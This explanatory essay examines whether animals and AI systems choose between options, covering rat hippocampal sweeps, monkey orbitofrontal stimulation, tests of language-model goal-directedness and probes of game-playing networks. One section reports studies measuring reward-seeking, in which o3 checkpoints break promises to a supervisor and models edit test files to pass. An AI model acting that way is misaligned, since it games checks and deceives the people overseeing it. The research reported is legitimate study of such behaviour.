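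A new solution that fits the problem is better evidence than giving up. Teschner watched a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar slid away six times while she turned to seize it. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, pulled it above the entrance, held it with her legs as she turned, and then drew it in. The observation is impressive, but it is an anecdote about one wasp and deserves the same caution as Fabre's.

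Moving a cricket does not change how much the wasp wants it, so these experiments do not test the desire criterion. *Toxic but Drank* (2010) describes a devaluation experiment on harnessed honeybees. The bees learned that an odour came before sugar, and began to extend their mouthparts when they smelled it. Later they tasted the sugar without the odour and then drank an unpleasant substance. Other bees had the same sugar and substance at unrelated times. The bees that had the two together responded less to the odour afterwards, so the odour seems to have reminded them of something about the sugar. But the sugar had always followed the odour, whether or not the bee responded, so the experiment tests what a bee expects after a smell rather than after its own action.

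Rats that pass both devaluation and contingency degradation provide much stronger evidence, but even they may not be comparing their options. Suppose a rat has one lever for pellets and one for sugar, and presses the pellet lever less after filling up on pellets. It may have compared the two foods, or it may have a separate tendency to press each lever that rises and falls with the value of that lever's food, with the stronger tendency determining which lever it presses without any comparison. The rat would press the sugar lever in either case, so telling the two explanations apart probably requires recording from its brain while it decides.

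## Recording and stimulating the brain during a choice

When a rat at a fork takes one path, its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it considered the other, but a recording from its brain might. If neurons that stand for the left path become active while the rat pauses, and the rat then goes right, it has represented an option it didn't take, as Drescher's simulated agent does with the cliff.

Most recordings of this kind come from the hippocampus, which helps rats remember places and find their way. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Someone who knows where each cell normally fires can estimate the rat's location from the cells' activity alone, but the estimate is sometimes a place where the rat is not.

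### Sweeps along the arms of a maze

*On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes an experiment that Johnson and David Redish published in 2007. They used two mazes. In one, rats ran through four T-junctions in a row and found food on only one side of the last. The correct route stayed the same for a whole session, and after a wrong turn at the last junction a rat had to run more than 3 metres before its next chance. The other maze had a single junction, and a high or low tone on each lap indicated which side would have food. Electrodes recorded 237 neurons in three rats over four sessions.

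Johnson and Redish first mapped where each neuron fired, then used Bayes' rule to estimate the location that the neurons represented at each moment. In its simplest form, the calculation treats the neurons as independent:

P(location | spikes) ∝ P(location) × P(cell 1's spikes | location) × P(cell 2's spikes | location) × …

Suppose a cell fires in 40% of brief moments when the rat is in the left arm, but in only 2% when it is at the junction or in the right arm. If the three places are equally likely beforehand, and this cell fires while a second cell of the same kind stays silent, the probability of the left arm is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.0196 + 0.0196), or 86%. If both cells fire, it rises above 99%. (Researchers use similar decoders, called probes, to look for unchosen options in language models.)

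While the rats ran towards the last junction, the decoded location closely followed their real one. When they paused there, the decoded location sometimes swept ahead along one arm and then the other. A sweep lasted 0.15 seconds on average, and sweeps took up about 9% of the rats' time at the junction. The sweeps went ahead of the rat much more than behind it, and along one arm at a time. Their direction tended to match the way the rat was turning, but some went left while the rat moved right.

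A decoded location that differs from the rat's real one could be a mistake, but Johnson argues that mistakes and memories should look different in the recordings. If neurons fire at random, cells that prefer places far apart will often fire together, and no single location will explain their firing well. In a sweep, cells that prefer neighbouring places fire together, in roughly the order they would if the rat ran down the arm.

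The four sessions varied a lot.

| Maze | Rat | Neurons | Correct choices | Sweeps per lap | Junction time in sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four junctions | first | 62 | 92% | 1.10 | 15% |
| Four junctions | second | 70 | 78% | 0.36 | 3% |
| One junction with tone | second | 72 | 63% | 1.10 | 9% |
| One junction with tone | third | 33 | 93% | 0.21 | 9% |

The third rat chose correctly on 93% of laps, although at least 79% of its laps had no detected sweep. Data from only three rats can't show why. The rat may have had sweeps that 33 neurons were too few to reveal. Or it may have already known the answer, while the second rat, which often got the tone task wrong, had more reason to look ahead.

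The effect of practice on the sweeps fits the second explanation. In the maze with four junctions, sweeps went down both arms on the early laps. As the rats learned the route, sweeps down the unrewarded arm became rarer, and eventually sweeps down either arm became less frequent. In the maze with the tone, where the correct side kept changing, sweeps down both arms continued throughout the session. The decline in the first maze resembles the change from goal-directed action to habit that outcome devaluation reveals in lever pressing, but here the change is visible in brain activity before the animal acts.

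### Looking back and forth

Rats at a difficult junction often stop and turn their heads towards one path and then the other. Psychologists in the 1930s named this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try the options without taking them. Johnson and Redish found that the location decoded from a rat's brain activity differed from its real location more often at places where rats kept changing direction.

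Rats look back and forth when they need to be flexible. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* reports that rats started doing this when the experimenters switched the arm that contained the reward, and that they do it more when they have to rely on their memory of a place than when they can rely on a fixed turn. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) repeatedly moved a reward and let rats find it again. Healthy rats looked back and forth more before they found the reward than afterwards. Rats with a damaged hippocampus did not show this difference, and they chose less accurately.

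People do something similar in virtual mazes. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people accepted or skipped a series of offers as they moved around. When an offer was barely worth taking or barely worth skipping, they paused longer, turned farther and changed direction more.

Hesitation alone is weak evidence that an animal is comparing its options. A simple thermostat set to 20 degrees may click on and off several times a minute when the room is near that temperature, because small changes in the reading keep crossing the threshold. A rat with two equally strong habits could swing its head from side to side for the same reason.

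### Why a sweep need not be an evaluation

To choose between two arms, a rat would have to represent what each one leads to and how much it wants that. A sweep shows at most that the rat represented part of the route. Many of the sweeps Johnson and Redish recorded stopped before the food. Johnson replies that a sweep could still be useful if it reached a place the rat had learned to value because food usually followed. He also notes that larger recordings might show the sweeps going farther. But he attributes the evaluation to other parts of the brain, and says the critical test is to record from those areas during a sweep.

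Later recordings made the sweeps look much less like a special response to a hard decision. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that hippocampal activity alternated between two upcoming paths about eight times a second while rats were running, without their having to stop and look. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the decision point but did not appear to directly control which path they chose.

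The theta rhythm is a regular wave of activity in the hippocampus and nearby areas that repeats eight times a second. Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, explains that when a rat is just wandering around, one cycle of the rhythm produces a sweep to one side and the next cycle a sweep to the other. The brain seems to do this by default. A rat at a T-junction has one path on each side, so even a scan unrelated to choosing would cover its options one after the other.

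Marshall, Ji and Burgess (2025) propose another use for the alternation. In their model, sweeps to the left and right help the hippocampus learn how places connect. If that is their main purpose, sweeps could be necessary for making a map but play no part in deciding where to go.

Three studies published in 2026 suggest that the default scan is only part of what happens. In one, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues recorded from rats that chased a piece of food on a string. The sweeps narrowed and followed the food. When a rat lost track of the food, the sweeps pointed towards it before the rat turned. The rats had not learned beforehand where the food would be, so the sweeps look more like attention than a search through remembered consequences. The sweeps also reversed when rats walked backwards.

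*Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation* distinguishes the regularly alternating sweeps from a second type that depends on learning. Once rats had learned where to find water, sweeps towards those places appeared between the ordinary ones.

The third study, *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction*, used a maze of small platforms where the direction of a rat's goal could differ from the directions in which the rat could move. Neil Burgess, one of the researchers, told Mesa that the sweeps seem to go towards the goal even when the rat can never go that way. This is good evidence that sweeps do not just anticipate the next movement. It also counts against the simplest reading of sweeps as a comparison of options, because a rat comparing its options would need to represent the platforms it could reach.

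Redish nevertheless regards sweeps towards goals as some sort of planning signal, and other evidence supports him. *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* found that when rats stood still during a memory task, their theta sequences tended to represent distant places, especially the one they would choose next. In 2025, the Redish Lab reported that the hippocampus represents places to avoid as well as places to approach when a rat is torn between the two, which is closer to how Drescher's agent treats the cliff.

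These recordings show that a rat's brain can represent a path before the rat takes it, and can also represent a path the rat never takes. Researchers have to interfere with this activity to find out whether the rat goes right because of what its brain represented about the left path, since the recordings don't show that.

### Scrambling the sweeps

In one recent experiment, neuroscientists used rats genetically modified so that light would activate cells that help set the theta rhythm. They flashed the light only while the rats were running, and timed the flashes to disrupt the order in which place cells fired. Each place cell still fired in its usual part of the maze, and the sequences that the hippocampus replays during rest stayed intact.

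The rats had to learn to return to the centre of a W-shaped track from either outer arm, then visit the outer arm they had not just come from. The return journey requires only a fixed response to a place, while the outward journey requires remembering the last visit. Four rats with disrupted sweeps learned the return journey about as well as eight controls, but their choices on the outward journey were indistinguishable from chance.

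The same rats spent about twice as long as controls at the choice point on outward journeys (a median of 1.5 seconds against 0.7) but still chose at random.

This is causal evidence that the order of hippocampal firing matters for a memory task, but it doesn't show that rats use sweeps to weigh their options. The disrupted rats may never have learned the rule, or may have forgotten which arm they had just visited. The light also activated cells that connect to other parts of the brain. The experiment did not remove the representation of either arm. Near the choice point, decoded locations still reached as far ahead as in the controls, but their timing was less regular.

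In 2019, the Redish Lab published evidence that disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also alters hippocampal sweeps while rats deliberate. The hippocampus therefore doesn't seem to produce the sweeps on its own, but this finding doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with them.

A more convincing experiment would change what a sweep represents. If a researcher could make the left arm seem to lead to better food, without changing anything else, a rat that compares outcomes should go left more often. Neuroscientists have done something similar with monkeys by changing how valuable a drink seems.

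### Making a juice seem better

Monkeys can choose between different amounts of two juices, and their choices show how much they value one relative to the other. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* explains that earlier recordings found three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. One group represents the value of an individual offer, even if the monkey turns it down. Another represents which juice the monkey chooses, and the third represents the value of the chosen offer.

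These were only correlations until 2020, when neuroscientists stimulated the area with small electric currents in two rhesus monkeys. An electrode cannot excite only the cells for one juice, because the cells for both lie mixed together. The experimenters got around this by using the way the cells adapt. An offer cell uses roughly the same span of firing rates whether the amounts in a session vary a little or a lot, so a few extra spikes stand for more value when the range is wide. If the current raises each signal by the same fraction *k* of its range, then:

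extra value of A − extra value of B = *k* × (range of A − range of B)

Suppose the offers of juice A range in value from 0 to 10, those of juice B range from 0 to 4, and *k* is 0.05. Stimulation then adds 0.5 to the value of A and 0.2 to the value of B, so the monkey should choose A more often. If the experimenter swaps the two ranges, the same current through the same electrode should make it choose B more often.

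As predicted, stimulation at 50 microamperes shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range of values across 96 sessions. The correlation was modest, at about 0.34, so many sessions did not fit the prediction closely. In 33 cases, the experimenters ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the amounts on offer. The monkeys' preferences usually moved in the predicted direction in these pairs too.

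The experimenters also considered whether the current might have confused the monkeys, making them fall back on the juice they usually chose. In these sessions, that tended to be the juice with the wider range. They therefore looked at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly and the range did not predict which juice was more popular. The effect remained and was, if anything, larger. The current also did not make choices noticeably more erratic. It generally made the monkeys respond faster, as they normally did when the juice they chose was worth more to them.

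In a separate experiment, the two offers appeared one after the other, and the experimenters stimulated the brain while one of them was on the screen. Currents of 100 microamperes or more made choices more variable and biased the monkeys towards the other juice. The experimenters suggest that cells for the juice on the screen were already firing fast, so the current could add fewer spikes to them than to the cells for the other juice. At these currents, the effect of the value range disappeared.

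The weak current provides better evidence than the strong one because many kinds of damage can make choices worse. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, by Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, reports that using light to silence a similar area in mice severely disrupted their choices between juices. The mice therefore need the area, but they might need it to recognise the offers or to remember them. The weak current shifted choices in a direction that depended on the range of values, which is very hard to explain unless the stimulated cells represent value. If the current had produced an urge to look left, or a simple liking for juice A, changing the amounts of juice should not have altered its effect.

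A thermostat's heater also responds predictably when someone tampers with the sensor, so a predictable shift is not enough to tell a chooser from a thermostat. But unlike the thermostat, which has no internal state for an expected outcome, the monkeys have a signal for each offer, and raising one signal relative to the other changes which offer they take.

The monkeys might still have two separate tendencies, one for each juice, with the stronger winning, as a rat with two levers might. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation of this area can disrupt the comparison of values while leaving the values of the offers unchanged. The comparison therefore seems to be a separate step that involves this area. It could be as simple as two groups of neurons that suppress each other until one wins. But if each group's activity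 represents what its juice is worth, such a contest is a way of comparing the juices.

It is less clear whether the value signals depend on a prediction of the juice. The monkeys had seen the symbols many times, so a symbol might have acquired its own value through past rewards, without making the monkey expect a particular juice. Outcome devaluation could also test this. If the signal for a juice depends on predicting it, and a monkey drinks its fill of that juice away from the screen, the signal should fall the next time the symbol appears, before the monkey has chosen the juice and tasted it again.

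## Behavioural tests on trained models

A trained language model is in some ways easier to test than a monkey. Researchers can run it through the same maze a hundred times without it remembering earlier runs, change a single character of its surroundings, and tell it what to aim for. They can also use some of the logic of the animal experiments without looking inside the network.

### A key with no door

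In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI, in text mazes. Each maze was a square grid with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and the model's current position. The model saw the whole grid, reasoned briefly and moved one cell up, down, left or right. It was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

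The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and in layout from completely open to mazes without loops. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in the densest mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the layout without changing the difficulty. They mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did. This is evidence against a crude habit such as always heading right, which would fail when the goal was on the left, but not against the rule "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way", because that rule does not depend on the maze's orientation.

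Mazes with a key are more informative, because an experimenter can make fetching the key pointless. In one maze, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key. This is much like contingency degradation, because the model could now reach the goal whether or not it fetched the key.

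The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key, but with about 100 runs of each, this gap could easily be chance.

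The detours resemble the behaviour of an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress the association when the key was useless. Alternatively, the model may have given too much weight to its instructions, which explained at some length how keys open doors, even when the maze had no door. Running the same mazes without that passage would help to tell the two explanations apart.

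The 75% figure also makes the effect look larger than it is. In the maze without a door, about 97% of the model's moves were optimal, so only about one move in fifty was a wrong move towards the key. Some wrong moves would go that way by chance.

In the other 83% of runs, the model left the key alone. Fetching it therefore usually depended on the door, which excludes the rule "always fetch the key". But a model following the rule "fetch the key if the map shows a door" would behave the same way without comparing outcomes.

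All these results come from one small model. Arghal and colleagues also tried mazes in which most cells stayed hidden until the model came near them, but gave up on these because the model kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far more capable model, made the same mistakes, though newer models may not.

### Unable, or not trying?

A model that takes a wrong turn may be unable to find the way, or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

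```
                      actual result − random result
goal-directedness = ----------------------------------------
                     result at full ability − random result
```

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it did no better than random behaviour. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, in contrast, does not account for what a system can do.

The difficulty is finding out what the model could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues use tasks made up of parts, test the model on each part, and simulate how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task. In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and must build the tallest possible two-block tower. It isn't told the blocks' heights, which are between 5 and 10 cm, but it can measure each block any number of times, with a random error of around 10% each time.

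In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block. The experimenters record its errors, then simulate 10,000 towers built by a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

Suppose there are five blocks. Two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model estimates heights well enough to reach 17.3 cm but its towers average only 16.6 cm, its score is:

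(16.6 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) = 0.70

Another model might measure so badly that 16.6 cm is the best it could do. Its towers would be just as tall, but it would score 1.

In a second task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as close in height as possible, which mainly takes thought. A third also requires it to build the towers while some of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with measuring.

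Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

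A model's score depended on more than its performance. Two GPT-4 models built a given pair of towers almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan, which lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the same task but scored very high, because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model.

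It is less clear that a low score reflects a lack of effort. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures each block once may be trading accuracy for brevity. It would then be balancing two goals, which gives little reason to think it isn't choosing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They also have to assume that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones. If a model makes little effort in the separate tests too, the simulation underestimates what it can do and its score comes out too high.

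They also counted how many measurements a model took when it could stop at any time, and how often it rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Repetition is hard to interpret here, as it was when experimenters moved the digger wasp's cricket. Language models can get stuck repeating an output, so a model that measures a block thirty times may be determined or may be in a loop.

A thermostat would get a perfect score on this measure because there is no gap between what it can do and what it does. It reads the temperature and works its switch as well in a heated room as on a workbench. So although the measure can distinguish a system that doesn't fully use its abilities from one that lacks them, it can't distinguish a chooser from a mechanism. Developers have also long since replaced all eight models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

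### Changing what a model believes its actions lead to

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever gets a high score. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. Stating the new belief in the prompt may not work, because a capable model may not believe it or may realise that it is being tested. When they tried this, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

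They therefore give the model the belief through further training. A language model writes thousands of memos, blog posts, academic papers and other documents that treat a false claim as true. In one set, OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to Python code with single quotes, while OpenAI's leadership wants double quotes. (Python treats the two the same.) One copy of the model trains on these documents, and another trains on a set with the two preferences swapped. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, so the copies cannot simply imitate behaviour they have read about.

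The documents describe two parties with conflicting preferences because, in early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that others would share it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

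gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them and the leadership doesn't − rate when the leadership wants them and the grader doesn't

If the gap is positive, the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the training had not fully changed it.

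They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, none of which had had safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The tendency to side with one party over another changed much less when neither was the grader, so the later checkpoints had not just become more obedient to whatever they read about.

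In a more serious version, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
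| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the experiment did not teach it to lie. It largely stopped breaking it when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar gap appeared in a task where the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

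Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. On one style choice, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap was 15 points for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to do the same, compared with 2 for the original.

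This design shares the main strength of a devaluation test run without food. Neither copy was rewarded for using single quotes while it read the documents, so reinforcement of that habit cannot explain the gap between them. The model has to combine a tendency to do what the grader scores highly with a separately learned fact about what that is. This meets something like Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, which a thermostat does not meet.

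It still does not show that the model compares its options. A model could follow the rule "write whatever the grader likes" and look up the grader's taste, without predicting how any piece of code would score. Some of the model's written reasoning is stronger evidence of comparison. In one run, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it could not finish, predicted that the tests would then fail, and decided to make a promise and break it. But Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand, and they warn that such reasoning often does not closely match what a model then does.

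A negative result would be hard to interpret, because models sometimes fail to recall the planted facts during a task, and the recipe needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. The trend over training also comes from a single run of one family of models. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one author suspects that training on fake documents will not work on future models that are better at spotting false information.

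### Would it stop if it no longer wanted the outcome?

Planting a belief about the grader changes the outcome a model expects from its code, but not how much it wants a high score. Outcome devaluation would do the opposite. Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests psychologists use on people, but say none of the existing tests can be applied directly to language models, because the tests typically run in real time and often use sounds or images. Devaluation doesn't seem to require real-time testing, sounds or images.

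One of their experiments comes close. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, so there was no reason to bother, and it built worse towers. But this instruction may reduce effort directly, as turning down a thermostat switches off the heater, without involving any expectation about what measuring achieves. The instruction also applies to everything the model does, so there is no second action to compare.

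A proper test would need two actions with different outcomes. For example, a model could use two search tools and learn that one returns weather records and the other shipping records. In a separate exercise that doesn't mention the tools, it would then learn that the shipping records are forgeries. Finally, it would be free to use either tool again, but neither would return anything. It would pass if it avoided the shipping tool from the first search, for the same reason as a rat that presses a lever less without tasting the food. To check that the model was not just avoiding anything to do with ships, the experimenter could repeat the test with forged weather records.

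### What broad competence proves

Each experiment so far tests whether changing one thing changes behaviour accordingly. Another approach is to work out what a system must know if it can reach a wide range of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

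The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the mouse on the ice could follow instructions, and an observer wants to work out how slippery the ice is only from the mouse's decisions. The mouse bets on what will happen when it tries to step right from the middle square 20 times, going back to the middle after each step. It can bet that it will land on the right at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and it succeeds if its bet is correct. Each bet requires a different first move, so the observer can tell from that move which bet the mouse chose.

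The mouse lands where it steps with a probability of 0.75. When *r* is 10, "more than 10" is clearly the better bet. The chance of landing on the right at most 14 times is 38%, and the chance of at most 15 is 59%. A mouse that always makes the better bet therefore switches bets when *r* reaches 15, and the observer can calculate the probability as 15/20, or 0.75. By repeating this for every action in every situation, the observer can build a complete model of the environment without looking at the ice.

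The theorem does not require a perfect agent. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, counting each subgoal as one step, and let δ be the largest share by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a given result, the estimate satisfies:

|estimate − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065 for goals of 100 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,000. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate knowledge.

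Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if an agent is good only at goals one step ahead, its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities, even when it is perfect at such goals. To choose the best next step, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

The theorem therefore does not apply to the thermostat. The thermostat's only goals are the temperatures on its dial, and it responds to the current reading without working through any sequence of steps. Its policy is the same whether an hour of heating adds 3 degrees or half a degree, so nobody could work out the heater's strength from the policy.

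Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem of 1970 only shows, under strong assumptions, that a good controller always responds to the same situation in the same way. Many people take the theorem to mean that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it, which would seem to imply that the thermostat contains a model. But if responding consistently is enough, even a device that does the same thing in every situation could count as a "model".

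Their theorem complements *Robust agents learn causal world models*, in which Richens and Everitt considered agents that cope with changes to their environment. Coping with such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. If their wiring is fixed, an agent only needs to know how often each of its actions turns on the pair to reach any goal involving them. If someone might disconnect one of them, the agent also needs to know which one controls the other.

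*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that sometimes choose at random and to agents that cannot see everything around them. It also shows that much simpler bets are enough. For instance, the mouse could choose between landing on the right several times in a row and slipping once. With *p* = 0.75, four landings in a row have a probability of 0.32, five have 0.24, and one slip has 0.25. If the mouse prefers four landings to a slip, but a slip to five landings, its choices show that *p* is between 0.724 and 0.755.

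Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of the extension to agents with limited sight. Because there is no time limit, an agent that sees nothing can still win these bets as often as possible by making the right first move and then moving at random. It may even win without knowing it. It needs understanding only for the first move, when it has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed, so its task looks much more like comparing two options than navigating a maze.

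The theorems prove that an agent's policy contains the information needed to predict outcomes. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show the agent uses that information to plan its choices. A table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem too.

Real systems may also not be competent enough for the guarantee to apply. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formal guarantee did not apply. Their procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment as long as the agents did well on average. A language model in a real workplace faces far more states, too many for anyone to offer it a separate set of bets about each one.

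### What a record of behaviour leaves open

If the mouse is wrong about the ice, its bets reveal what it believes rather than how slippery the ice is. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure then recovers the agent's own model, provided the agent acts consistently on it. But the observer must be free to set any goal and see how the agent responds, whereas someone auditing a trained model often has only a record of what it did in situations that happened to come up.

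In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove strict limits on what anyone can infer from records of an agent's behaviour. The agent's internal model may differ from the real environment, and the agent may face situations unlike those in the record. One of their proofs constructs a model that fits everything the agent did but sets the outcomes in all other cases to one extreme or the other. The record fits this model as well as it fits more moderate ones, so it cannot rule any of them out.

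Imagine a delivery robot that people have watched only on dry days, which make up 80% of the year. It behaves as if its short route works on three dry days out of four, and its long route on 70% of days whatever the weather. Nobody knows what it believes about the short route in the rain. Over a whole year, it could expect the short route to work on anything from 60% of days, if it thinks rain always blocks the route, to 80%, if it thinks rain never does. If it has to commit to one route for the year, neither the existing record nor more observations on dry days would show which one it will pick.

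## Plans inside game-playing networks

If we watch the delivery robot only on dry days, we can't tell what it expects from the short route in the rain, but we might be able to if we could read its expectations from inside the machine. Researchers have tried to read expectations this way in networks that play games, where the options are few and anyone can check which is best.

One of the games is Sokoban, in which the player has to push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. The levels in these experiments are 8 by 8 squares, with some walls, four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level impossible to finish, which is why Sokoban is a popular test of planning.

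In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which is recurrent, meaning that it keeps an internal state from one move to the next. In the version that most later work studies, each of three layers holds a grid of activations that lines up with the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick. It trains by reinforcement learning and has no built-in simulator of the game or procedure for searching through future moves. Yet it rivals programs that have both, and it solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. This behavior looks like planning, but a good set of rules of thumb might also produce it.

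### Reading and editing a network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans in a DRC network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. One probe took the 32 activations at a square and predicted which way the network would next push a box off that square: up, down, left, right or never. The probe has 32 weights for each answer. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

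Suppose there were only two activations, 1 and 0, and that the weights were (1, 0) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "never":

score for "left" = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

score for "never" = 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1

The probe's answer would be "left".

A probe can be accurate even if the network has no plan, because the probe might work out the answer itself from the network's copy of the board. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using tiny probes, with 160 weights each, and comparing them with the same kind of probe trained on the board alone, which did far worse. Another common control is an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes probes that read the positions of the pieces from a network trained on the board game Othello, but fail on a network with random weights.

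A network may hold information that it doesn't use. Someone could train a probe to predict from a thermostat's temperature reading whether the people in the room are wearing jumpers. The probe might do quite well, but jumpers play no part in how the thermostat works.

Activation steering tests whether a network uses what a probe reads. The researcher adds a vector to the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues used the probe's own weights as this vector. In the example, adding the weights for "never" turns the activations from (1, 0) into (0, 1). The score for "left" falls to 0 and the score for "never" rises to 1, so the probe's answer changes to "never". If the network relies on the same information, it should now leave the box where it is. A large enough change could disrupt any network, so researchers also need to try random vectors of the same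 size.

### Making the network follow a worse plan

Bush and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict where the player would walk and another to predict where the boxes would go. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected paths leading the player to the boxes and the boxes to the targets, though sometimes a step was missing.

These plans took time to form. When the experimenters gave the network 15 extra ticks by keeping the player still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, the plan that the probes read predicted the network's later actions steadily better. In some levels, the plan began as a direct route that could not work and changed into a longer one that could. Several parts of the plan grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The changes of route suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are individual examples,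 and Bush and colleagues rely more on their steering experiments.

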